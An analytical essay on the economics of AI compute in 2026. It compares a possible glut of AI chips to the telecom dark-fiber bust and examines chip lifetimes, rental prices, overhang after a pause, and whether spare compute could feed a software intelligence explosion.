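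AI developers are large buyers of compute, and the compute used in their largest training runs has kept growing about 5-fold a year even as algorithms have improved. Multiplying that growth by the range of efficiency gains in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a 10-fold to 30-fold yearly increase in effective compute. A developer with a fixed budget would buy the same number of chips however efficient its algorithms became, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1, but these developers have also been raising their budgets.

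### Supply and demand in late 2026

By late 2026 the world was short of compute. MacCarthy cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of demand for 56 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, against 51 gigawatts of new facilities, and for 86 gigawatts in 2028, against 68. (Analysts measure data centers by the electric power they draw.) Amazon's chief executive said in July that the company would spend $220 billion during the year and still not have enough capacity, according to Tunguz (2026), an investor's blog.

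The compute shortage has been expensive for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In November, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had gone from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, and attributed the change mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. If many chips had been idle, their owners would have competed to rent them out, and short-term contracts should have been cheap. Anthropic is only one buyer and was growing unusually fast, but it was paying high prices for compute, whereas fiber prices were collapsing in 2001.

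Chip supply was also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. The table shows how much demand must grow for reasons other than lower prices (*G*) to keep all those chips in use. It uses the formula above with a 3-fold yearly gain in efficiency.

| Elasticity | Growth needed if the rental price of compute stays the same | Growth needed if the rental price falls by a third |
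|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 1 | 2.6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.5-fold | None |

These figures may be too low for AI agents, which do long tasks and depend heavily on how fast chips move data. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in the same year, because newer chips are better suited to it. Demand from agents would then have to grow about 1.8 times as much as the table indicates.

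Several measures of demand grew faster than the supply of chips. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, growth of about 18-fold a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 15 times its level a year earlier. By one estimate, consumer spending on AI more than tripled in a year, to $40 billion. These figures measure chip use only indirectly, because a token from a small model takes much less compute than one from a large model, and Anthropic may have taken some of its customers from competitors. But if spending triples while the supply of compute grows 2.6-fold and sellers' margins don't change, rental prices have to rise.

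Even during a shortage, some chips may sit idle because they have no electricity. Chips and electricity are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of data centers and found that the time it takes to get power affects their returns more than energy prices or taxes do. Suppose a company has installed chips that need 100 megawatts, but the grid can supply only 60. Two fifths of the chips stay off, even though demand hasn't fallen. A better algorithm gets more work out of the chips that are running but can't turn on the rest.

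Dark fiber also lacked equipment it needed, in its case transmitting equipment, but carriers could have bought that and mostly chose not to because they had too few customers. A company with unpowered chips has customers waiting, so the chips will probably sit idle only until the power arrives and then go straight into ordinary use. Idle chips in a warehouse are therefore evidence for the first premise only if their owner could power them and still leaves them off.

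### Whether the shortage will become a glut

MacCarthy predicts that today's shortage will turn into a glut and thinks the US government has no tools to prevent it, because investors are free to seek the highest return even if together they cause a crash.

The forecasts that MacCarthy cites, however, show a shortage at least through 2028. In the Morgan Stanley analysis, it grows from 9% of demand to 21%. But if efficiency triples, lowering the elasticity by just 0.1 reduces the compute needed by about 10%, enough to erase the whole shortfall for 2027, and nobody knows the elasticity that accurately. Utilities have also found "phantom" data centers in their waiting lists. Companies had requested power they might not need, sometimes by sending the same request to several utilities. Some of the demand that planners see may therefore not exist, just as internet traffic was not doubling every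 100 days when telecom executives thought it was.

Supply could also arrive faster than expected. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which MacCarthy cites, expects data center capacity to double in 2027 despite local bans and $260 billion of canceled projects. Broadcom helps make AI chips for Google, and Epoch AI estimates that those shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had twice the total computing power of those shipped in the second quarter.

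*After the AI Crash* (2026) makes a financial case for expecting a glut. It cites an estimate that the planned investment needs $2 trillion a year in revenue, and contrasts this with the $13 billion that OpenAI and the $4 billion that Anthropic earned in 2025. Anthropic's revenue has since risen to $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fortune, or $68 billion a year. That is still only about 3% of $2 trillion. Revenue was up 47% from the previous quarter, and at that pace Anthropic would reach $2 trillion a year on its own in a little over two years. But growth had been 144% a quarter earlier, and if it keeps slowing like that, the industry will fall far short of $2 trillion.

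The best argument against a glut is that AI can create demand for compute beyond today's customers buying more of today's services. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the compute needed for a fixed AI task to keep falling at least 4-fold a year, but they describe several reasons this might not free up any chips. More advanced models may need much more compute, and a large share of useful work may require them. In cybersecurity, cheaper AI gives attackers and defenders a reason to use more of it, since each has to keep up with the other. Developers may also use the extra capacity for AI research or for simulations that generate training data.

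A lab could use a very large amount of spare compute for its own research, whereas carriers had no similar use for their spare fiber. That research may produce a model that attracts customers who had no use for the old one. Until it does, research can make up for weak customer demand only as long as investors keep paying for the chips.

Companies can also order fewer chips when demand weakens, which should limit any surplus, but their contracts make it harder to cut orders. Fortune reported that Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If AI companies have signed such contracts expecting growth to continue, much of the capacity could arrive after growth has slowed.

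Suppose capacity doubles in a year, algorithms become 3 times as efficient and demand grows only in response to lower prices. With an elasticity of 0.8, customers would use only 40% of the chips at the old rental price, but they would use all of them if the price fell to about a third. The owners would then have stranded capacity but very few idle chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, the rental price would have to fall to a twelfth for all the chips to be used. Many owners could not cover their running costs at that price and would switch chips off, creating an AI equivalent of dark fiber.

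## How long unused capacity stays useful

Chips that owners switch off in a glut are a reserve only if they are still worth switching on when demand returns. Conduit and undersea cables from the telecom boom were still worth using, but Walsh (2026), in *The AI boom's infrastructure problem*, doubts that idle data centers would stay useful as long. Walsh describes unused cable as "passive and patient" and says data centers are expensive to run and full of hardware that loses value quickly. The chips do lose value quickly, but other parts of a data center age much more slowly.

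### Matching the layers

| Layer | Share of cost | Physical life | Economic life | Can the owner move or resell it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber: right of way and conduit | Most of the cost of a new route | Over 25 years so far | Over 25 years so far | Only in place |
| AI: land, building and grid connection | About a third of a site, together with power and cooling | Decades | Probably decades | Only in place |
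| Fiber: strands | Small | Decades | 12 years or more, unless better fiber replaces them | Only in place |
| AI: installed power and cooling | Counted with the building | Probably a decade or more | Until new chips need a different design | Partly |
| Fiber: terminal equipment | 10 to 20 times the cost of the strand it lights | Longer than its economic life | A few years during the boom | Yes |
| AI: chips and servers | About two thirds of a site | 7 to 9 years or more | Roughly 2 to 8 years, depending on prices | Yes |

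The lifetimes of buildings, power and cooling are rough judgments, because few large AI sites are more than a few years old. The cost shares come from Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts its capital cost at $12.9 billion and the power available to its computers at 340 megawatts. Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter very skeptical of the AI boom, cites an analyst's figure of about $14 million per megawatt for construction. At that rate, the site without its computers would cost $4.8 billion, or 37% of the total. The remaining $8.1 billion is about $37,000 for each of the site's 220,000 chips, including servers and networking, which is close to what such chips cost in 2023.

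Like conduit, a grid connection works with whatever equipment comes next, so a 100-megawatt connection can power chips of any generation. It is also slow to get. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the wait for power matters more than its price, which matches the result of the Carnegie Endowment's model. As long as that is true, a site that already has power should find a buyer even if its first owner goes bankrupt. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, expects that a crash could leave utilities and infrastructure funds with cheap assets of this kind.

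Data center power and cooling equipment can become outdated while it still works, as Lumen's old strands did, because newer chips produce more heat. Alderson's *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* lists the power draw of successive Nvidia chips: 300 watts for the V100 of 2017, 400 for the A100, 700 for the H100 and 1,000 to 1,200 for the B200 of 2024. The B200 needs liquid cooling, so most halls built for air cooling would need a complete refit to hold it, though they could still house older chips as they are.

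New terminal equipment let old fiber strands carry more data, but a new chip does not improve older chips and competes with them for customers.

In a data center, better chips instead raise the value of the grid connection. If chips do 40% more work per watt each year, the same megawatt supports 3.8 times as much computing after four years. By comparison, wavelength-division multiplexing raised the capacity of a fiber strand about 100-fold in four years.

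### How long chips last

Chips rarely wear out within a normal working life. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 855 days of error logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 848 A100 and A40 chips produced 63,253 errors, but 61% of these were memory errors on four chips, and nearly all of those came from a single chip. Only six chips had a double-bit error, which the built-in correction can't repair. The machines were available 99.5% of the time.

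Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Delta's operators physically replaced A100s at a rate of 0.36% a year and H100s at 0.82%, although the H100 figure covers only 146 days. If the A100 rate stayed constant, 97% of the chips would still work after eight years. The rate may well rise with age, but large operators have kept older chips running. Google retired its last P100s nine years after their launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 from its cloud after eight.

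Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, gives a much shorter life, one to three years, and blames heat, constant use and little maintenance. Zeoli traces that figure to one 2024 post quoting an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's infrastructure chief has since said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old chips run at full utilization. Zeoli also explains that another common figure, a 9% yearly failure rate at Meta, is misleading because Meta was counting interruptions to a training run, and a restart fixes most memory errors.

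All these data come from chips in use. A chip stored for years would avoid much of the wear but could still lose software support. After eight years, Nvidia dropped support for the V100's generation from CUDA, the software most programs use to run on its chips.

### What companies assume and what buyers pay

Accounting rules make companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life, which is called depreciation, and the big technology companies have been raising their estimates of that life. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper 2026) reports that estimates for servers have risen from three or four years to five or six. In early 2025 Meta moved to five and a half years for most of its servers, while Amazon cut its estimate for some equipment from six years to five because AI hardware was improving faster. The investor Michael Burry estimates that companies will understate depreciation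 by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Cooper is not persuaded that the longer lives are unreasonable. An accounting life is how long one company plans to use its equipment, so two companies can sensibly choose different lives for the same chip. The schedules are therefore also weak evidence about how long surplus chips could sit unused and still be useful. A chip that Amazon retires after five years may serve somebody else for another three. But Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip that still works may not be worth much, because rivals may be able to buy the same computing far more cheaply.

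Used chips become very cheap. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a V100 that cost $10,000 in 2018 sold secondhand for $60 in March 2026, a drop of over 99% in about eight years. An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900, a drop of 84% in about six years.

Rents have fallen less. According to Zeoli, an A100 rented for $4.10 an hour in 2020 and for $1.02 to $1.58 in 2026. Running one costs about $0.40 an hour, nearly all for data center space rather than electricity, so it still rents for roughly three times its running cost. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029.

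The H100 even became more expensive to rent. One-year contracts bottomed out at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and had risen to $2.35 by March. A Korean news article, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), attributes a further jump in September to companies that could not get enough newer chips. A Chinese-language newspaper article, *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (星島日報, 2026), puts the rise over the year to November at nearly 60%, but notes that the increase may reflect tight credit. Companies that can't borrow to buy new chips may be renting old ones.

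There were also signs that the market was turning. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. In the same week, rents fell for the newer B300 and rose for the B200, H200 and H100, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rental prices also depend on how they are measured. In mid-October an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions but was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

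### When a five-year-old chip is worth running

If the work that new chips do per watt grows at a yearly rate *g*, a chip that is *t* years behind needs this much more power for the same work:

power needed by the old chip ÷ power needed by the new chip = (1 + *g*)ᵗ

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts *g* at 40%. At that rate, a five-year-old chip needs about 5.4 times (1.4⁵) as much power as a new one for the same computation. An older Epoch AI analysis found that the efficiency of AI chips doubled every three years, or grew 26% a year, which would make the ratio 3.2.

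Whether the old chip is worth running depends on the price of the work. Using Zeoli's figures for an H100, the new chip costs $40,000 with its share of servers and networking, runs 6,132 hours a year and costs $0.40 an hour to operate. Spread over six years, ignoring interest, the purchase price adds $1.09 an hour, for a full cost of $1.49. If running costs rise in proportion to power, the chip five years behind costs 5.4 × $0.40, or $2.15, to do the work the new chip does in an hour.

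At the September 2026 market rent of $2.75, the owner of the old chip would still make $0.60. If the price fell to $1.49, the owner would lose $0.66 and should switch the chip off. In general, an old chip covers its running costs until:

*t* = log(price ÷ running cost of a new chip) ÷ log(1 + *g*)

| Price of the work a new chip does in an hour | Oldest chip worth running if efficiency grows 40% a year | If it grows 26% a year |
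|---|---|---|
| $2.75, the market rent in September 2026 | 5.7 years behind | 8.3 years behind |
| $1.49, the full cost of a new chip | 3.9 years behind | 5.7 years behind |
| $0.80, twice the running cost of a new chip | 2.1 years behind | 3.0 years behind |

In a glut, competition would push the price toward the level in the bottom row, so the oldest chips would be switched off first. Alderson expects chips to hold their value longer because efficiency gains are slowing, and the last column shows how much difference that could make.

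A shortage of electricity can also make it worth replacing old chips that still cover their running costs. Chips five years behind can do only $0.51 of work an hour at the September price with the power that one new chip uses, which leaves $0.11 after running costs. The new chip would leave $1.26 even after its purchase cost is also deducted. A company that can buy new chips but can't get more power should replace the old ones.

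The gap between old and new chips varies more than a single growth rate implies. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 used V100s and ran it for a year. On an average grid, used equipment could emit about 4 times as much carbon per token as current hardware with a model of 8 billion weights, and over 40 times as much with one of 70 billion. The formula predicts that chips seven years older use about 10 times the power.

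Used equipment also saves much less on purchase costs for large models than for small ones. The study's speed figures imply that about $50,000 of used equipment could match a $600,000 system of eight B200s on the small model, but matching it on the large model would take about $515,000. Each old chip has too little memory to hold much of a large model, so the work has to pass through a long chain of chips. Even for small models, the study found that used chips made financial sense only where electricity was cheap.

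### What better algorithms do for old chips

Old chips are partly like fiber because better algorithms let them do more work after they are installed. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a five-year-old chip can do 243 times as much AI work of a fixed quality as when it was new. That is a larger gain than WDM gave a fiber strand between 1997 and 2001, and it requires no change to the installed chips.

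However, the same algorithms also run on new chips. If they triple the output of old and new chips alike, an old chip still needs 5.4 times as much power as a new one for the same work, and the price of that work will probably fall. Better algorithms therefore give no lasting protection to an owner who rents out old chips. They do help an owner who wants a particular capability and can afford the electricity, because an old fleet that was too small for the job may become large enough.

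As with the chess programs, some new methods won't run on old machines, though software can partly make up for the hardware's limits. Cao and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on their V100s with software that gives each chip as little as one layer of the network and passes only the results from chip to chip.

Ornn argues in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download, also keeps older chips useful. In the paper's comparison, the cheapest suitable open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model cost. Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it has some financial interest in an active rental market.

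### Colossus 1 gets a new user

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all the computing capacity of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, whose AI division competes with it. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* says the company would get over 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month and use them to serve its subscribers. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*, SpaceX said the chips include H100s, H200s and newer GB200s. The H100 had been on the market for more than three years.

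The price suggests that Anthropic badly wanted the capacity. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and its newer sister site. Either side could leave with 90 days' notice, so the end date is weak evidence that anyone expects to want H100s in 2029. Under terms the companies later amended, the monthly price rises to about $3.1 billion at full delivery, and neither side can give notice before January 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

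The deal shows that a very large fleet of chips can pass from one AI developer to another in about a month, much faster than anyone could build a replacement. It is weaker evidence of how long unused chips stay useful, because Anthropic took these chips during a severe shortage, when even quite old chips are worth running.

### How long an AI surplus could wait

The chips in a new surplus would probably be fairly young. Zeoli calculates that if the installed base grows 50% a year, the average chip is less than two years old. Suppose a glut begins with chips two years behind the newest ones, and prices later recover to the full cost of a new chip. By the table above, the idle chips could stay useful for about two years if efficiency grows 40% a year and almost four if it grows 26%. If prices instead returned to their September 2026 level, the chips could stay useful for roughly four to six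 years. An owner who cared little about electricity costs might still use them after five to seven years, when they would reach the age at which cloud companies have retired older chips.

By comparison, the surplus of transatlantic fiber capacity lasted about 12 years, and conduit on land has lasted more than twice as long. The second premise of the overhang argument therefore holds for chips for only a few years.

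Keeping an unused chip installed is also expensive. By Zeoli's figures, space for an A100 costs about $3,150 a year, while a used one with 40 gigabytes of memory sells for $1,900. An owner who expected a long slump would do better to sell the chip or store it in a warehouse, and bringing it back into service would then take time.

Sites with power could stay useful much longer, but they need chips to do any computing. Alderson estimates that a data center takes two to three years to build and that new chips take 6 to 12 months to arrive. A developer that took over an empty site with a working grid connection and suitable cooling could save a year or more. It would fill the site with the latest chips, as carriers put the latest optics on old fiber.

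## Would unused compute make AI capabilities jump?

If a glut left 40% of the world's AI chips idle and developers later found a use for all of them, the number of working chips would rise by two thirds. The largest training runs usually grow 5-fold a year, so if they grew in proportion to the number of working chips, they would gain about four months of normal growth. If 90% of the chips were idle, like the fiber strands in TeleGeography's estimate, the runs could grow tenfold, which normally takes about 17 months.

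Idle chips could bring forward more than a year's growth in training runs only if a very large share of chips were idle, though a developer could also move busy chips from other work to training. Even then, capabilities would jump only if a lack of compute had been holding them back. Slow last-mile lines held back Internet traffic after 2001, so cheap long-distance fiber did not make it surge.

### Looking for precedents

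In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for technologies that had stalled for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, while one of their main inputs kept improving. If pauses create overhangs, such a technology should grow unusually fast after the pause until it is back on its old trend. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* concludes that there are none.

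Heninger went through several hundred graphs from two collections. One has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced. The other has 21 case studies, most of which track the best performance achieved to date.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War shifted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963, when a jet car first set the record. Jet engines had been developing for aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. From 1963, speeds rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Record-breaking cars cost tens of millions of dollars at most. If more money had been at stake, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and the jump would have been smaller.

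The graph that looks most like an overhang comes from fiber optics. It shows the data rate of a fiber multiplied by the distance the signal can travel, which rises steadily, stalls, and then climbs quickly back to its trend. This happened because engineers improved fiber systems in generations, and the fourth generation, which used amplifiers and wavelength-division multiplexing, needed three changes at once, so it came late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators show a similar pattern for similar reasons. A technology can therefore stall and then surge without any stockpile of unused inputs.

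Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Scientists halted all recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and the strict guidelines that replaced the halt a year later are still partly in force. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, skilled people. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs will improve more slowly too. Fast cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, but AI is one of the main markets for GPUs.

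A reader's comment on the AI Impacts blog objects that AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. Most other technologies may lack overhangs because they are limited by research into the technology itself. The close link between training compute and capability partly supports the objection, but it doesn't answer the point about demand, because compute would probably get cheaper more slowly during a pause.

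The survey is also weaker evidence about a glut than about a pause, because a search for interrupted trends would miss a case like fiber. In 2001 nobody had stopped Internet companies from using fiber. The Internet was still growing, but the supply of fiber had grown faster.

### Catching up after a pause

*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) argues that a temporary pause would make a fast takeoff more likely once it ended. Belrose also expects alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, to stagnate during the pause, even though the pause is meant to allow time for such preparation. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general AI system to experiment on, and Belrose thinks their theories from that period have aged badly.

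The size of the jump depends heavily on how fast compute and algorithmic efficiency grow during the pause. Suppose that governments cap the largest training runs for three years, while the world's compute still grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithms still become 3 times as efficient each year. A developer with the same share of the world's chips could then make its next run about 475 times as large in effective compute. If the cap discouraged investment, so that compute grew only 1.5-fold a year and efficiency 2-fold, the next run could be 27 times as large.

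Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, points out that a pause leads to rapid progress only if two conditions are met. First, the restriction must end suddenly or developers must find a way around it. Second, developers must then be able to catch up with where they would have been. A ban might end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival country's progress alarms the government. A ceiling that rises gradually would avoid the problem.

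It is less clear whether developers could catch up. Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained a model of that size in 2018. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, that run would have had about an eightieth of the effective compute of the same run in 2022. A developer that only waits for more chips would therefore catch up partway. To catch up fully, researchers would have to keep finding better algorithms during the pause.

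After a pause, developers would have less help in catching up. They learn from each large training run how to do the next one, so a run of 10²⁸ operations goes better if they did one of 10²⁷ the year before. New models also bring in revenue, attract researchers, produce training data and speed up research. A pause interrupts all of this, and Stein-Perlman concludes that full catch-up is less realistic than a simple extrapolation suggests.

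A model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a rough idea of how much faster progress might be. It covers the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months without a pause. Compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does, and research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. If the lab pauses for *p* months at the start and then devotes its usual half of compute to research, the period lasts *u* months, where:

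2^(*p*/12) × (2^(*u*/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1

| Pause | Length of the period afterwards | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 1 year | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

Progress after the pause is much faster but not instantaneous, and the lab never makes up all the lost time. Instead of catching up after a one-year pause, the lab could follow its original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute and use much of the rest for safety research. The model's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Heninger doubts its assumption that chips keep arriving at the same rate.

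### Lead times and cautious investors

Epoch AI argues that developers can't scale up suddenly even if nobody restrains them. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between planning an AI model and deploying it. A lab can rent up to $30 million worth of GPUs almost at once, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years to build. At $300 billion, chipmakers would need to build new factories, which takes four or five years.

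Investors also have reason to scale up in steps. A thousandfold increase would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. Three tenfold increases would let investors check the results of each before spending more. *GATE*, the economic model of AI automation, implies that investing $25 trillion at once would be optimal, which Epoch AI calls dubious. On Epoch AI's figures from about 2025, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 if it kept growing at its recent rate, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

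Some lead times are shorter than these. For example, xAI built the original Colossus data center in 122 days. Anthropic's $895 billion in spending commitments suggest that companies will sometimes sign up for several steps before seeing the results of the first. A lab can also enlarge its training runs for a year or two without more total compute by taking chips from other work.

The lead times apply to chips and buildings that don't exist yet. Idle chips in a finished data center need no new factory or power plant, and Anthropic took over Colossus 1 in about a month. If everyone else must wait years to expand their compute tenfold, a large reserve would be unusually valuable to whoever controlled it. Its owner would still have a reason to scale up in steps, because an algorithm that works well at one scale may not work at a much larger one.

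### When spare capacity can improve itself

Probably the most important difference between unused fiber and spare AI chips is that the chips can run systems that search for better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more or better systems. Engineers at equipment makers designed better optics, and the amount of unused fiber didn't affect how long that took them. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback between AI systems and algorithms could become a runaway loop with extremely fast progress.

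Feedback alone is not enough for that. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *C* the capability of AI systems. The condition is:

(effect of *A* on new improvements) + (effect of *C* on new improvements) × (effect of *A* on *C*) > 1

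Each effect is an elasticity, here the percentage change that follows a 1% change in its cause. The first term accounts for ideas getting harder to find as algorithms improve, and in most industries it is well below 1. The rest is AI's contribution to its own development. If the first term were 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency would have to add more than another 0.5% to the flow of improvements, by making AI a better researcher, for the total to exceed 1.

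Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, productivity would rise 2.4-fold at the lower rate and 4-fold at the higher one. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and note that the gain per point has been rising.

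### Can researchers make up for scarce chips?

The loop could also stall for lack of compute. A new training method usually has to be tested, which takes chips. If a lab had a million AI researchers but only enough chips for ten experiments a week, most of the researchers would have little to do.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the disagreement as a single number, the elasticity of substitution, or σ. It measures how easily a lab can replace research compute with labor, whether human or AI. When σ is above 1, more labor can make up for scarce chips, for example by designing better small experiments. When it is below 1, each input soon becomes useless without more of the other. If compute *K* and labor *L* have equal weight, the standard formula for research input is:

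research input = (½*K*ʳ + ½*L*ʳ)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies labor while compute stays the same.

| σ | Research input with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 time | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |

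Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so they looked at how far the companies shifted toward compute. Their estimate was 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion without more chips.

But experiments also needed more compute as models grew. If researchers need tests close to the size of the latest model, the relevant input is research compute divided by the compute used to train that model. Using this measure, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and a software-only explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. If ideas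 did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off such an explosion without AI.

Neither estimate can settle the question. The only ratio of research to training compute available for them was OpenAI's in 2024, which was 1 to 3, and both estimates apply it to all four companies in every year. This is a particular problem for the lower estimate, because a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a more recent model of the feedback loop, leaves out experiment compute.

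A low σ makes a purely software-driven explosion less likely, but it makes spare chips more important. With σ at 0.5, 1,000 times the labor only doubles research input, because compute limits it. If the lab then got ten times as many chips for experiments, research input would rise from 2 to about 20 times its original level. With σ at 2.58, the same chips would raise it by only about 7%, and the lab would do better to use them to run more AI researchers. People who think compute would stop an intelligence explosion therefore have the most reason to ask how many chips could suddenly become available.

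The gain would be smaller if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the full training run and the lab also uses its spare chips to train a larger model. If each experiment then needs ten times the compute, a lab with ten times the research compute can run no more of them than before.

Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable algorithms help mainly in large training runs, which suggests that progress would slow if compute stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the feedback loop but thinks the effect is small. Companies probably measure their algorithmic progress over a few months, during which training runs grow little, so their estimates should include little of the benefit from scale. Davidson wants companies to publish the figures that would show whether this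 is right.

Data quality may be a separate bottleneck. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better methods. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, far too few to show much of the benefit from algorithms that need scale. If the result holds for larger models, spare chips will speed up progress partly by generating or filtering data.

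### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic in 2026. Cotra (2026) summarizes its findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's capabilities progressed about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR thinks AI automation is the main reason the faster pace has continued, but its published report omits the reasoning and most of the evidence it found most informative. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

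Cotra infers that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms supply a share *s* of progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast, which is 2.5 to 3 times if *s* is between a half and two thirds. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times and assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, with σ at 1. The researchers' output must then rise by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4-fold to 9-fold. New ideas also get harder to find, so the necessary speedup may by now be about 10-fold. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12-fold.

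If this is right, σ can't be very low. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, adding labor alone could at most double research input, which would not be enough to produce the acceleration. But Anthropic's compute has also been growing very quickly, and AI may have helped the company learn more from each experiment. Either could produce the acceleration even if labor is a poor substitute for compute.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Over the summer, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day each to over $7,000. At 250 working days a year, $7,000 a day is $1.75 million per researcher. Patel expects the feedback to be fast because AI research resembles the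 parts of mathematics where AI already excels, in which persistence and knowledge of many fields can solve well-defined problems.

A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong offers a different explanation for Anthropic's speedup, which is that Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's rate showed no such change until late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this explanation. It found that the earlier acceleration coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) and more compute for each answer. One coding test that allowed models only five attempts showed no acceleration.

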